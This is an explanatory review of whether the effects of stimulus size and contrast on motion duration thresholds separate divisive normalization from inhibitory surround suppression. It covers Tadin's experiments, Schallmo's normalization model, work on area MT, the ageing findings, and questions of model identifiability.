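# Can the effects of stimulus size and contrast on motion perception separate divisive normalization from excitatory-inhibitory suppression, and what follows for explaining vision networks?

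## The size and contrast experiment and its two explanations

When bold stripes drift across a screen for a few hundredths of a second, people need to see a large pattern for longer than a small one to tell which way it moves. This effect is called spatial suppression. If the stripes are faint, people need less time for the larger pattern, which is called spatial summation. Tadin, Lappin, Gilroy and Blake reported this reversal in 2003, and several other groups have found it since.

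The slowing is strange, since a large pattern contains everything a small one does. Most explanations start from neurons in the visual cortex that respond less when a stimulus extends too far, but researchers disagree about why. One account is that neurons inhibit their neighbours, and that the extra time a large pattern needs measures how strongly they do so. Another is that the cortex divides each neuron's response by the activity around it. Inhibition might carry out this division, but other processes could too.

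The answer matters for studies of clinical conditions. Schallmo, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Suppression and facilitation of human neural responses*, note that researchers have run the task with people who have schizophrenia, autism, migraine, epilepsy and several other conditions, and have drawn conclusions about neural processing from the results. Researchers still commonly read the effect as a sign of inhibition. For example, Serrano-Pedraza, Luna and colleagues (2026) begin *Relationships between surround suppression, cross-scale interactions, and figure-ground motion segregation* by counting it among the "well-known inhibitory mechanisms in motion perception".

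### The task

The stimulus is a grating, a disc of light and dark vertical stripes that drift left or right. Its size is the angle it spans at the eye, and one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Its contrast is the difference in brightness between its lightest and darkest points, divided by the sum of the two brightnesses, so 0 percent is a uniform grey and 100 percent is white against black.

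In Schallmo and colleagues' version, each trial starts with a small square at the centre of the screen for 400 milliseconds, to hold the observer's gaze, followed by a blank screen for 150 milliseconds. The grating then appears for between 6.7 and 333 milliseconds, the screen goes blank again, and a mark appears as the cue to answer. The observer presses the left or right arrow key with no time limit, so the task does not measure reaction time. The gratings were 1, 2 or 12 degrees across, had a contrast of 3 or 98 percent, and drifted at four cycles per second. At that speed a grating moves only a tenth of a cycle in 25 milliseconds, which gives an idea of how little motion people can work with.

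The experiment measures the duration threshold, the shortest presentation at which an observer reports the direction of motion with a set accuracy, such as 80 percent. Experimenters find it with a staircase, which makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after errors. *Altered visual cortex excitability in premenstrual dysphoric disorder* (2022) describes a simple staircase that starts with a 150-millisecond grating. Two correct answers in a row shorten the grating's duration and one error lengthens it, in steps of 16.7 milliseconds that later shrink to 8.3. The duration settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is one half. If p is the probability of a single correct answer, then p² = 1/2, so p is about 71 percent.

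Schallmo and colleagues used a related statistical method, with 30 trials for each combination of size and contrast in each of four runs. They fitted a curve of accuracy against duration and found the duration that gave 80 percent accuracy. Arranz-Paraíso, Read and Serrano-Pedraza (2021), in *Reduced surround suppression in monocular motion perception*, ran 40 trials per staircase and targeted 82 percent accuracy. For eight observers viewing gratings of 85 percent contrast with both eyes, they found average thresholds of 26.5 milliseconds at a size of 1 degree and 44.9 milliseconds at 7 degrees.

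Milliseconds from two laboratories are hard to compare. Gratings this brief have to fade in and out, and somebody must decide when they begin and end. Schallmo and colleagues count the time during which contrast is above half its maximum, while Arranz-Paraíso and colleagues use a bell-shaped fade and count two standard deviations of it. The same bell-shaped flash would be about 18 percent longer on the half-maximum rule. Researchers therefore usually summarise the effect of size within one observer, by a size index:

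size index = log₁₀(threshold for the small stimulus) − log₁₀(threshold for the larger stimulus)

A negative index means spatial suppression and a positive one means spatial summation. Arranz-Paraíso and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and report +0.233 for their eight observers, which is −0.233 in the convention used here. Both values mean that observers needed to see the large grating for about 1.7 times as long as the small one.

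Because the index depends on the ratio of the two thresholds, any factor that multiplies both cancels out. But the index alone doesn't show which threshold changed. An index closer to zero can mean that an observer has become better with large gratings or worse with small ones. Interpreting the index as the strength of suppression therefore requires looking at the separate thresholds as well.

### Receptive fields, surrounds and area MT

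A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene where a stimulus can make the neuron respond. A stimulus in the area around it, called the surround, has little or no effect by itself but changes the response to a stimulus inside the receptive field. A neuron shows surround suppression if its response drops when a grating grows past the receptive field. Spatial suppression is an effect on a person's thresholds, so the claim that surround suppression causes it needs separate evidence.

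Much of that evidence concerns area MT (hMT+ in humans), a region of visual cortex whose neurons are selective for the direction of motion. For neurons that respond to the centre of gaze, Schallmo and colleagues report receptive fields about 5 degrees wide in MT and 1 to 2 degrees wide in the areas where visual signals first reach the cortex. A 2-degree grating therefore fits inside the receptive field of a typical central MT neuron, while a 12-degree grating extends far into the surround. These sizes are consistent with the hypothesis that MT is responsible for the suppression. But the large grating also extends into the surrounds of neurons in the earlier areas, which send signals to MT, so suppression could start there.

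### Dividing and subtracting

Models of these neurons usually have two inputs that depend on the stimulus. The excitatory drive, E, raises the response, R, and the suppressive drive, S, lowers it. S pools activity over a wider area than E does. The models differ in how they combine E and S into R.

In divisive normalization, the excitatory drive is divided by the suppressive drive plus a constant:

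R = E / (S + σ)

The constant σ (sigma) prevents division by zero when the screen is blank. For weak stimuli, where S is much smaller than σ, the denominator hardly changes, so the response depends almost entirely on E. When S is much larger than σ, the response depends on the ratio of E to S.

In subtractive suppression, the model takes away a share of the suppressive drive:

R = E − kS

Here k is a positive number that sets the strength of the suppression. Since neurons cannot fire at negative rates, R stops at zero.

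Division and subtraction are easiest to tell apart when the surround is held constant. Suppose a surround cuts a neuron's response from 40 spikes per second to 20. If it divides by two, it will cut a weaker response of 10 to 5, but if it subtracts 20, it will silence the weaker response. An experimenter who could control centre and surround separately might see this difference directly. A single grating doesn't allow this, because raising its contrast raises both drives, and enlarging it changes S and often E too.

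Schallmo and colleagues cite a subtractive model of the thresholds by Tadin and Lappin from 2005 and a divisive one by Betts and colleagues from 2012. A subtractive model cannot produce the reversal at low contrast if E and S are both proportional to contrast, because contrast then multiplies the whole expression E − kS, and enlarging the grating changes the response in the same direction at every contrast. It can produce the reversal if E and S have different sensitivities to contrast, so that suppression is weak at low contrast and relatively stronger at high contrast. Researchers disagree about whether this is biologically reasonable or an extra assumption that should count against the model.

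### Arithmetic and cause

Both formulas describe how the response depends on the stimulus, but neither specifies what happens at the synapses when the response falls. Inhibition might rise, with inhibitory neurons releasing more of their transmitter, GABA, onto the cell. Alternatively, excitation might be withdrawn because the neurons that had been exciting the cell become less active. Schallmo and colleagues list animal studies that support each possibility, and note that inhibition may also fall when excitation is withdrawn.

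"Divisive" describes the arithmetic of suppression and "inhibitory" describes its cause, but the debate often treats them as competing answers to one question. Inhibition can subtract or divide. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) describes an artificial network with two inhibitory populations, one that subtracts from the activity of the excitatory units and one that divides it. In *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026) recount that shunting inhibition, which works by making a cell's membrane leakier, turned out to subtract from firing rates when acting alone, although theorists had at first expected it to divide a neuron's response. They add that a balanced change in excitation and inhibition together can produce division.

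Nor does withdrawn excitation settle the arithmetic. Take a neuron whose response is proportional to its total excitatory input. If every input loses the same fraction of its activity, the response shrinks by that fraction, which is division. If one input that had been adding a fixed amount goes silent, the response drops by that amount, which is subtraction. All four combinations are possible:

| | Inhibition rises | Excitation is withdrawn |
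|---|---|---|
| **The surround divides** | An inhibitory population scales the response down, as in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* | Every excitatory input loses the same fraction of its activity |
| **The surround subtracts** | Shunting inhibition acts alone, as Song and colleagues describe | An input that had added a fixed amount goes silent |

Real circuits can also combine features of both explanations. In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026) present a model in which inhibitory cells reduce the excitation that neurons within an area send to one another. The model's steady response closely matches the normalization formula, and its cause could fairly be described as either inhibition or a loss of excitation. Pal and colleagues call normalization a "computational-level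 description" that various mechanisms can implement.

Divisive normalization and excitatory-inhibitory suppression are compatible, because divisive normalization is a claim about the arithmetic of responses, while excitatory-inhibitory suppression is the view that responses fall because of interactions between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The direct alternative to the divisive formula is a subtractive one, so evidence for division is not, without further argument, evidence against inhibition.

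### Dissociation and identifiability

A behavioural dissociation is a result in which one manipulation has opposite effects in two conditions. Here, enlarging the grating raises thresholds at high contrast (suppression) and lowers them at low contrast (summation). Such results tempt researchers to infer two mechanisms, because a single process that grew stronger with size would seem to move thresholds in only one direction. Schallmo and colleagues describe the usual pairing, in which inhibition explains suppression, while excitation from the surround, or receptive fields that expand at low contrast, explains summation.

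A single process with a peak can also produce the reversal, so the reversal does not establish how many mechanisms are involved. Water helps a plant in dry soil and harms it in a bog, and one curve of growth against moisture describes both effects. Neurons could behave similarly if their response rises and then falls as a grating grows, and the size at which it peaks depends on contrast. Schallmo and colleagues proposed normalization as a process of this kind. The reversal does rule out any model in which increasing the size changes the response in the same direction at every contrast, such as a subtraction with both drives proportional to contrast.

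A harder problem is identifiability, or whether the available data could, even in principle, single out one mechanism or one set of parameters. If two models predict the same result for every stimulus in an experiment, more observers, more trials and better screens will not separate them. Similarly, measuring a rectangle's area more accurately does not reveal the lengths of its sides.

A model of neural responses can predict behavioural thresholds only with a linking rule, an assumption that converts a response into a duration. Schallmo and colleagues assume that the threshold equals a criterion divided by the response, where the criterion is the amount of evidence an observer requires before deciding. Doubling both the response and the criterion leaves every predicted threshold unchanged, so thresholds alone cannot distinguish a stronger neural response from a lower criterion.

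Motion thresholds may not distinguish division from subtraction. The preprint *Suppression and facilitation of motion perception in humans with single motion stimulus* argues that the two predict exactly the same thresholds once the model is complete, and that a complete model needs about 10 to 12 variables. An experiment with three sizes and two contrasts yields six thresholds per observer, fewer than the model has variables.

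Other data may distinguish the models better, because whether models can be told apart depends as much on the measurements as on the models. *Filter-based models of suppression in retinal ganglion cells* (2025) compared a subtractive and a divisive model, with equal numbers of free parameters, against the responses of the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. The two models differed in how well they predicted responses not used for fitting.

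The same question arises for artificial networks trained on visual tasks, because researchers now study them with the stimuli physiologists use. *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction and provide insights into underlying cortical circuits* (2021) tested network units for surround suppression with gratings from 5 to 45 pixels wide, and *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) measured contrast curves for units in models of mouse visual cortex. If a unit's output falls as a grating grows, its network may be using division, subtraction or some other computation, and the curve alone may not show which. In an artificial network, however, the experimenter can also read every weight and change any unit.

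## The case that the effect measures inhibition

The researchers who discovered the reversal proposed the inhibition account. Tadin, Lappin and Blake have defended it, and Betts, Sekuler and Bennett extended it to ageing. It rests on three claims. First, many direction-selective neurons respond less when a high-contrast pattern spreads into their surrounds. Second, observers decide between left and right by accumulating evidence from these neurons, so they need to see the pattern for longer when the response is weaker. Third, the surround weakens the response through inhibition. If all three are right, comparing a person's thresholds for small and large gratings shows how strongly neurons in their visual cortex inhibit one another, without a scanner or electrodes.

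Most of the evidence concerns the link between suppressed neurons and thresholds. Little of it concerns inhibition itself, which is where the account is most open to challenge.

### The 2003 experiments

Tadin, Lappin, Gilroy and Blake started from a mismatch between perception research and physiology. Perception researchers had mostly used faint or noisy patterns to study how size affects motion sensitivity, and had found that motion is easier to perceive in larger patterns. Physiologists had used high-contrast patterns to record surround suppression in neurons. By measuring duration thresholds, the group could vary size and contrast independently.

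Five observers judged gratings that faded towards their edges and drifted at 2 degrees per second. At 2.8 percent contrast, duration thresholds fell as the grating grew and levelled off at about 40 milliseconds. At high contrast, they rose fourfold as width increased from 0.7 to 5 degrees, giving a size index of about −0.6. Suppression gave way to summation as contrast fell to about 5 percent.

Other stimuli gave the same pattern. Moving random dots produced suppression at high contrast and summation at low contrast. Adding flickering noise to a grating of 46 percent contrast turned suppression into summation, so the noise made large gratings easier to judge. Red and green stripes of equal brightness, which give a weak motion signal, also produced summation.

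The group also tested the neural explanation without brief flashes. After watching motion in one direction for half a minute, people tend to see motion in the opposite direction, and researchers attribute this aftereffect to adapted motion-selective neurons. If a large, high-contrast grating suppresses those neurons, it should adapt them less. In three observers, as the grating got larger, the aftereffect weakened at 26 percent contrast and grew at 2.8 percent.

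The group attributed the effect to area MT largely because of its spatial scale. Thresholds rose most steeply for gratings wider than 2.7 degrees, which are large enough to reach the surrounds of central MT neurons and much larger than receptive fields in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Suppression also weakened with distance from the centre of gaze, where MT receptive fields are larger. This argument assumes that the quality of motion perception follows firing rates, and that observers rely on surround-suppressed neurons rather than the "wide-field" MT neurons that prefer large patterns.

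### A subtractive model of the thresholds

In *Optimal size for perceiving motion decreases with contrast*, Tadin and Lappin (2005) put the account into equations and fitted them to new data. Their observers judged the motion of patterns of random light and dark pixels in eight sizes, from 0.25 to 6 degrees, and four contrasts, from 9 to 92 percent. At the higher contrasts, thresholds were lowest at one size and rose on either side of it. This best size was about 1 degree at 20 percent contrast and 0.5 degrees at 92 percent. At 9 percent, they found no best size.

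The simplest of their three models gives the centre and the surround separate contrast gains. A gain function turns contrast, c, into a strength that rises and then levels off:

G(c) = A · cⁿ / (cⁿ + c₅₀ⁿ)

Here A is the ceiling, c₅₀ is the contrast at which the gain reaches half of that ceiling, and n sets the steepness. The centre and the surround each have their own values of all three. The model then brings in the width of the stimulus, w, with a for the extent of the centre and b for that of the surround:

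E = G_E(c) · erf(w/a)

S = G_S(c) · erf(w/b) · (b/a)

The error function, erf, climbs from 0 to 1 as the stimulus outgrows each region, so a narrow centre fills up quickly and a wide surround slowly. The factor b/a gives a wider surround more total weight. Finally, the model subtracts the suppressive drive, which Tadin and Lappin call inhibition, adds a baseline response R₀, and converts the result into a threshold:

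R = R₀ + E − S

threshold = criterion / R

The last line is the same linking rule that Schallmo and colleagues use.

In the fitted model, the reversal occurs because the surround's gain rises much more with contrast than the centre's. When contrast increases from 9 to 92 percent, the centre's gain less than doubles, from 50 to 94 percent of its maximum, while the surround's gain increases seventeenfold, from under 6 percent to 95 percent. For a pattern that covers the whole surround, the model subtracts about 12 units from the centre's 50 at the lower contrast. At the higher contrast, it subtracts about 214 from the centre's 93, so only the baseline keeps the response above zero.

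The separate-gains model had the right components but fitted the data badly. Tadin and Lappin scored each model by squaring its error in every condition, dividing by the variance between observers, and summing the results. With 32 conditions and ten fitted quantities, noise alone would produce a score near 22, but this model scored 113. It predicted a best stimulus size of 0.7 to 0.9 degrees at every contrast, whereas the observers' best size halved as contrast increased.

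Two alternatives did much better. The Size model, which scored 8.2, lets the excitatory centre shrink as contrast rises. The Drive model, which scored 17.3, keeps both regions fixed but makes the surround's influence depend on how active the centre is. To fit the data, though, the Drive model needed a surround only about 10 percent wider than the centre, which Tadin and Lappin call unrealistic. It fit poorly when they forced the surround to be wider than 2 degrees.

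These results support the inhibition account less than they seem to. In the best-fitting model, the ratio of the surround's gain to the centre's is the same at every contrast, and the excitatory centre shrinks almost fourfold as contrast rises from 9 to 92 percent. Inhibition still lowers the response, but two people could differ in spatial suppression because their excitatory centres differ. All three models are also subtractive, so comparing them did not test subtraction against division.

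### Evidence from area MT

The 2003 experiments led to the prediction that surround suppression in MT should weaken at low contrast, as physiologists had already found in V1. Pack, Hunter and Born confirmed this in monkeys in 2005, in recordings that Tadin and Lappin cite. Brain imaging suggests that the same area is involved in people. *The neural basis of centre-surround interactions in visual motion processing* reports that signals in several motion-selective areas fell when the surround moved in the same direction as the centre, and rose when it moved in the opposite direction. A gap between centre and surround eliminated the effect in all of these areas except hMT+.

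Correlations like these don't show whether hMT+ causes the behavioural effect. Tadin, Silvanto and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Improved Motion Perception and Impaired Spatial Suppression following Disruption of Cortical Area MT/V5* using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil on the scalp induces currents in the cortex underneath. One pulse per second for 15 minutes leaves the stimulated patch less excitable for some time afterwards. If hMT+ normally suppresses the perception of large moving patterns, disrupting it should improve that perception.

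Six observers judged gratings with a radius of 1.2 or 8 degrees, shown to the left or right of where they were looking. Before stimulation, average thresholds were 20 milliseconds for small gratings and 58 for large ones. The researchers stimulated left hMT+, which mainly handles the right half of the visual field. Thresholds for large gratings on the right fell by 0.072 log units, or about 10 milliseconds on average, while thresholds for small ones did not change. The size index for gratings on the left stayed the same, and stimulating early visual areas did not weaken suppression either.

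The pattern rules out the possibility that stimulation merely made the gratings look fainter, because that should have raised thresholds for small gratings. Tadin and colleagues also address whether MT inherits its suppression from earlier areas. They point out that surround-suppressed neurons appear in every layer of MT except the input layer, which suggests that the suppression arises within MT.

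The effect was modest, however. Stimulation improved the size index on the affected side by 0.072 from a baseline of −0.46, which removed about a sixth of the suppression. Stimulation also makes both excitatory and inhibitory cells in a patch of cortex less excitable. Tadin and colleagues consider interference with inhibition the most parsimonious explanation, but say the exact mechanism remains undetermined. Stimulation could also have impaired a circuit in hMT+ that suppressed responses by withdrawing excitation. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for a causal role of hMT+ than for inhibition. The recordings in *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* (Liu, Haefner and Pack, 2016) suggest that surround suppression is only part of the neural explanation.

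### From group differences to inhibition

Tadin and Blake (2005), in *Motion Perception Getting Better with Age?*, set out an argument from ageing that addresses inhibition more directly. Work on old monkeys had suggested that inhibition through GABA becomes less effective with age. If inhibition produces surround suppression, that suppression should be weaker in older people, and their neurons should respond more to large, high-contrast patterns. Older people should therefore judge the direction of such patterns better than young people do.

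In *Aging Reduces Center-Surround Antagonism in Visual Motion Processing* (Betts, Taylor and colleagues, 2005), younger observers showed the usual reversal. Older observers had somewhat higher thresholds on average and showed normal summation at low contrast, but at high contrast their thresholds hardly changed with size. They did better than the younger group on large, high-contrast gratings, by about 30 percent according to Live Science's *Old People See Big Picture Better*.

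The older group did better, but only with large, high-contrast patterns. Worse performance overall would tell us little about any particular mechanism, because slower decisions, poorer attention or trouble following instructions would normally make people worse at everything. An advantage limited to these patterns needs a more specific explanation, and an obvious candidate is the loss of a process that normally suppresses responses to them.

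Researchers have found weakened suppression in people with schizophrenia and in people with a history of depression. The depression result closely resembles the stimulation result, since these patients were better than normal at judging the motion of large patterns and normal with small ones. Tadin and colleagues note that other work had linked old age, schizophrenia and depression to GABA deficits, but add that matching behaviour does not show that the same mechanism is impaired.

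A difference in thresholds between groups supports an explanation based on inhibition only if one group has weaker inhibition in the relevant part of cortex and no other difference between the groups could be responsible for the thresholds. Both conditions are in doubt for ageing.

Older and younger people may also differ in effective contrast. If a high-contrast grating looks fainter to older people, they should find it easier to judge when it is large and harder when it is small. Tadin and colleagues could rule out this explanation for magnetic stimulation because thresholds for small gratings did not change. The same check cannot rule it out for ageing, because Live Science reported that young people were faster with small bars, so separate evidence is needed.

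The excitatory centre could also change with age. In *Spatial characteristics of motion-sensitive mechanisms change with age and stimulus spatial frequency*, Betts, Sekuler and Bennett (2012) fitted three models to thresholds from younger and older observers. Their Gain model, with separate contrast responses for centre and surround, explained ageing just by widening the excitatory centre. The Drive model also fitted reasonably well, and suggested that suppression from the surround declines with age. Betts, Sekuler and Bennett preferred the Gain model because its receptive field sizes were the most plausible, while the Drive model again made the centre about as large as the surround.

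This is awkward for the inhibition account, and it comes from three of the researchers who had proposed weaker inhibition in older people. The same thresholds imply an inhibitory change under one model and an excitatory change under another. The choice between them depended on whether the fitted sizes seemed physiologically plausible, which had to be judged using information from outside the behavioural experiment. Tadin and Lappin had rejected their own separate-gains model because it fitted badly. However, Schallmo and colleagues class the 2012 model as divisive, so the two models may not use the same arithmetic.

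The ageing effect also doesn't hold everywhere in the visual field. Park, Nguyen and McKendrick, in *Ageing elevates peripheral spatial suppression of motion regardless of divided attention*, tested 20 people aged 19 to 34 and 18 people aged 61 to 77 with high-contrast gratings 10 degrees from where they were looking. The older group showed more suppression, especially for the largest gratings, whereas a general loss of inhibition predicts less. Park and colleagues also cite reports that older people show stronger suppression on contrast tasks and have higher GABA levels in their visual cortex. They conclude that a simple theory of reduced inhibition does not explain the findings cleanly. Stimulus duration seems to matter too. *The effect of aging on spatial suppression*, a doctoral thesis, found no reduction in older adults' suppression when moving stimuli stayed on for longer, and suggests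 that inhibition may cause the effect only with brief stimuli.

The observer's task can change the sign of the effect. Taylor and Kizel (2026), in *Task demands alter whether spatial suppression or summation is observed*, showed 14 younger and 14 older people gratings that varied in both direction of motion and orientation. When observers knew in advance which they would have to report, they showed spatial suppression for motion. When they learned this only after the grating had gone, or had to report both, both groups showed summation. The stimuli were identical, so any account that depends only on how the surround responds to the stimulus has trouble explaining the change. The task might alter inhibition through attention, or it might alter how people use the evidence they have. A patient group that finds the task more demanding could therefore show weaker suppression even if its inhibition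 is intact.

### The contrast-sensitivity objection

Aaen-Stockdale, Thompson, Huang and Hess argued in 2009 that the effect might occur without surround suppression. People can detect a large moving grating at a lower contrast than a small one. If both have a contrast of 99 percent, the large one is further above its detection threshold, which means its effective contrast is higher. The large grating's motion may be harder to judge only because of this higher effective contrast.

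The researchers showed observers two overlaid gratings drifting in opposite directions, which look like flicker when their contrasts are equal. They measured how unequal the contrasts had to be before observers saw motion in one direction. At a fixed high contrast, observers needed a greater imbalance for larger patterns. When the researchers set each pattern's contrast as a multiple of its own detection threshold, the effect of size disappeared.

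In *Low-level mechanisms do not explain paradoxical motion percepts*, Glasser and Tadin (2010) tried the same correction on brief motion in a single direction. The contrast needed to detect a stimulus depends on how long it lasts, so an ordinary staircase would have undone the match each time it changed the duration. They therefore measured accuracy at fixed durations.

Four observers judged random-pixel patterns with radii of 0.67 and 10 degrees. The small pattern's contrast threshold was on average 3.5 times higher, so equalising effective contrast meant lowering the large pattern's contrast from 99 to about 28 percent. This made the large pattern easier to judge in nearly every case, but all four observers still did considerably worse with it than with the small one. Three new observers showed the same result with gratings.

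The reply holds for duration thresholds, where differences in contrast sensitivity may contribute to the effect of size, but a large part of the effect remains when they are removed. The reply does not show that Aaen-Stockdale and colleagues were wrong about their own task. Glasser and Tadin suggest that opposing motions engage other suppressive interactions, and that the flickering stimuli, which lasted almost ten times as long, are less suited to revealing surround-suppressed MT neurons.

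Another dispute is about the sudden onset of brief stimuli. Churan, Richard and Pack found that spatial suppression vanished when a stationary pattern preceded the motion. Glasser and Tadin answer that the stationary pattern also made the task easier, so observers could detect shifts that were probably too slow for MT neurons to register. They also cite reaction-time experiments in which suppression was equally strong with and without a stationary pattern first. Even if they are right, their evidence supports the involvement of a suppressive surround, and a surround that divides responses would produce the same results.

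### Do different measures of suppression agree?

Yazdani and colleagues raised a different problem in 2015 when they found that two common behavioural measures of suppression do not correlate across people. One is the effect of size on duration thresholds for motion. The other is the extra contrast people need to detect a target when another pattern surrounds it. Researchers have interpreted both as signs of cortical inhibition.

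Defenders of the inhibition account can reply that the motion task may depend on inhibition in hMT+ and the contrast task on inhibition in earlier areas, and that the two need not be equally strong in the same person. The stimulation study is consistent with this, since only stimulation of hMT+ weakened suppression of motion. But if the index reflects inhibition in one area, it cannot measure a person's cortical inhibition in general. That weakens the argument from ageing and illness, which often starts from evidence of a general GABA deficit.

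Another possible reply is that a size index includes the errors in both its thresholds, and this noise can hide a real correlation. The motion index is not just noise, though. Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza (2018), in *Testing the link between visual suppression and intelligence*, found that it correlated with IQ at 0.43 in 50 volunteers, compared with 0.71 in an earlier study by Melnick and colleagues. This link also complicates comparisons between patients and controls, because groups with different average IQ might differ in suppression for that reason.

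In their 2026 conference report, Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues compared the effect of size with the cross-scale interaction, in which a static coarse pattern makes it harder to see a fine pattern move. They describe both as inhibitory mechanisms, but they too found no correlation between people's scores on the two.

The same report challenges Tadin and Blake's suggestion that suppressing large, background-like motion helps people pick out moving objects. On their account, the weaker suppression behind older people's advantage would also give them trouble with moving backgrounds. *Spatial suppression promotes rapid figure-ground segmentation of moving objects* supports the suggestion, reporting that people with stronger suppression were better at separating a moving object from its background, and that practice at this strengthened their suppression. But when Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues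 asked observers to report the orientation of an ellipse moving against a background that drifted the opposite way, they found no correlation between the observers' thresholds and spatial suppression. The thresholds did correlate with the other supposedly inhibitory measure, the cross-scale index, so the segregation task was reliable enough to reveal a relationship with at least one of the two.

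## The case that division alone explains the effect

If two supposed measures of inhibition don't agree across people, perhaps inhibition isn't needed to explain the effect of size. Schallmo and colleagues took that position in 2018, arguing that a single divisive formula produces both suppression at high contrast and summation at low contrast, without a separate mechanism for each.

They also claim that inhibition does not drive the suppression, but they base that claim on their results with the sedative lorazepam and their GABA measurements, not on the formula.

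### The thresholds

The ten observers in the first experiment showed the usual reversal of the size effect between 3 and 98 percent contrast, with gratings 1, 2 and 12 degrees across. The size index depended strongly on both size and contrast (p = 0.000004). Schallmo and colleagues plot the thresholds without listing them, but Tzvetanov (2019) reads the averages across their experiments as about 30 to 150 milliseconds, with most between 50 and 100. In *Suppression and facilitation of motion perception in humans*, he argues that such thresholds cannot favour division over subtraction.

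Observers needed at least as long with the 2-degree grating at 98 percent contrast as at 3 percent. This result poses a problem for the model, discussed later.

### Building the model

Reynolds and Heeger published the model in 2009 to explain effects of attention. Schallmo and colleagues used it without the attention part. The model describes a population of neurons, each with a preferred position and orientation.

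The model represents the grating as a smooth hump of activity over position and orientation. The hump's height is the contrast, c, and its width, w, is 1, 2 or 12. A narrow blur of this hump gives the excitatory drive, E, and a wide blur gives the suppressive drive, S. In the basic model, Schallmo and colleagues set the excitatory blur to a width of 5 in space and 25 degrees in orientation, and the suppressive blur to 40 and 50 degrees.

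Blurring lowers a hump's peak, and it lowers a narrow hump more than a wide one. If every width is the standard deviation of a bell curve, and each blur is a weighted average, the drives at the centre of the grating are:

E = 0.196 · c · w / √(w² + 5²)

S = 0.0995 · c · w / √(w² + 40²)

The leading constants come from the blur in orientation, which is the same for every grating. The response is R = E / (S + σ), with σ = 0.0002.

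Next, the model takes the largest response in the population, which always belongs to the neurons centred on the grating. Schallmo and colleagues justify this step with recordings from monkeys, in which a small pool of neurons well matched to the stimulus can account for the animal's performance. The linking rule then divides the criterion by this peak response to give a threshold.

The criterion is 300 for gratings of 3 percent contrast and 650 for gratings of 98 percent, which puts the results on the scale of milliseconds. Working the six conditions through these formulas gives:

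| Contrast | Width | S ÷ σ | Peak response | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 0.37 | 4.2 | 71 |
| 3% | 2 | 0.75 | 6.3 | 48 |
| 3% | 12 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 58 |
| 98% | 1 | 12 | 14.3 | 45 |
| 98% | 2 | 24 | 14.1 | 46 |
| 98% | 12 | 140 | 6.3 | 103 |

The predicted threshold more than doubles between the smallest and largest gratings at high contrast, and falls by almost a fifth at low contrast.

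### Why one formula gives both effects

When the grating's width increases from 1 to 12, the excitatory drive E grows 4.7-fold and the suppressive drive S grows 11.5-fold at every contrast. The response rises if E grows by a larger factor than S + σ, and falls if E grows by a smaller factor.

At 98 percent contrast, σ is tiny compared with S, so the denominator grows almost as fast as S as the grating gets larger. It grows about 10.7-fold, and the response drops to less than half. At 3 percent, σ makes up nearly three quarters of the denominator for the smallest grating. Because σ stays constant, the denominator grows only 3.9-fold, which is less than the growth of E, and the response rises by about a fifth. Contrast multiplies both drives but not σ, so the formula can reverse the effect of size, which a subtraction with both drives proportional to contrast cannot do.

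With these values, the effect of increasing the width from 1 to 12 reverses at a contrast of 4.4 percent, where the suppressive drive for the smaller grating is about 0.55 times σ. Tadin, Lappin, Gilroy and Blake saw the reversal at about 5 percent in 2003. This agreement is a weak test of the model, because Tadin and colleagues used different gratings and Schallmo and colleagues chose values that would put the reversal between 3 and 98 percent.

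Even at low contrast, the response begins to fall once the grating is large enough for S to exceed σ. This is why the predicted response at 3 percent contrast is higher for a width of 2 than for a width of 12.

### The argument from parsimony

The model's main attraction is that it produces a complicated pattern from few assumptions. Its two drives respond to contrast in the same way and differ only in how widely they pool. Tadin and Lappin's separate-gains model instead gives each drive its own three contrast constants.

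Their best model let the excitatory centre shrink almost fourfold as contrast rose. Normalization gets a similar result with fixed pooling widths. In the calculation above, the response peaks at a stimulus width of about 4 at 3 percent contrast and about 1.3 at 98 percent. Someone who measured only the best size might conclude that the receptive field had shrunk, even though the neuron was pooling over the same area. Schallmo and colleagues point out that neurons in monkey visual cortex often respond best to larger stimuli at low contrast.

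Researchers had already used the formula for early vision, attention, smell and decision-making, and Schallmo and colleagues kept its parameters close to earlier values or to realistic values for visual neurons. The formula therefore deserves more credit than one invented to match six thresholds. Schallmo and colleagues also acknowledge that they were not the first to connect it with motion thresholds. In 2015, Rosenberg and colleagues had used weaker normalization to explain why people with autism did better than others at judging motion.

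All of this supports the claim that one process is enough to explain the effect. It is much weaker support for that process being division, because another formula might also explain the effect. Schallmo and Murray (2018), in *Concerning suppression and facilitation of motion perception in humans*, grant that this kind of criticism is "reasonable in principle", though they dispute some of Tzvetanov's points.

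### Seven adjustable values and two criteria

The model's simplicity is harder to judge once every adjustable value is counted. Schallmo and colleagues set the values by hand and looked for a qualitative match. They did not test whether a subtractive model would match the same thresholds as well. Their parameter table lists seven values in the basic model (four pooling widths, σ and the two criteria) as adjusted to the data, but the experiment provides only six average thresholds. A model with the wrong structure could still fail to match the thresholds under these conditions, but a good match is not surprising.

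The values also change between experiments. The suppressive pooling width is 40 in the basic model and 15 in the version for the people whose GABA the researchers measured, although both groups were healthy adults doing nearly the same task. A coding error made the gratings in the later experiments about a sixth smaller, but that is far too little to explain the change. Schallmo and colleagues say they make no claims about specific values, only about relationships such as suppression pooling more widely than excitation. That's reasonable for showing that a formula can work, but it means nobody should use this model to infer the strength of normalization from a patient's thresholds.

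The second criterion is a bigger concession. With a criterion of 650 at both contrasts, the model would predict a threshold of 104 for the faint 2-degree grating and 46 for the bold one. Observers should then need more than twice as long when the grating is faint, but they needed no longer than when it was bold.

Schallmo and colleagues had evidence that the neural response alone could not explain this. They scanned 27 people viewing 2-degree gratings and found much stronger responses at 98 percent contrast than at 3 percent, both in hMT+ and in early visual cortex, the areas where visual signals first arrive. If thresholds depended only on the size of these responses, they should have been lower at high contrast. Something else must affect thresholds at one or both contrasts, and the second criterion stands in for it. They suggest it may be onset masking, in which the sudden appearance of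 a stimulus interferes with seeing it. Researchers think this masking is stronger at high contrast.

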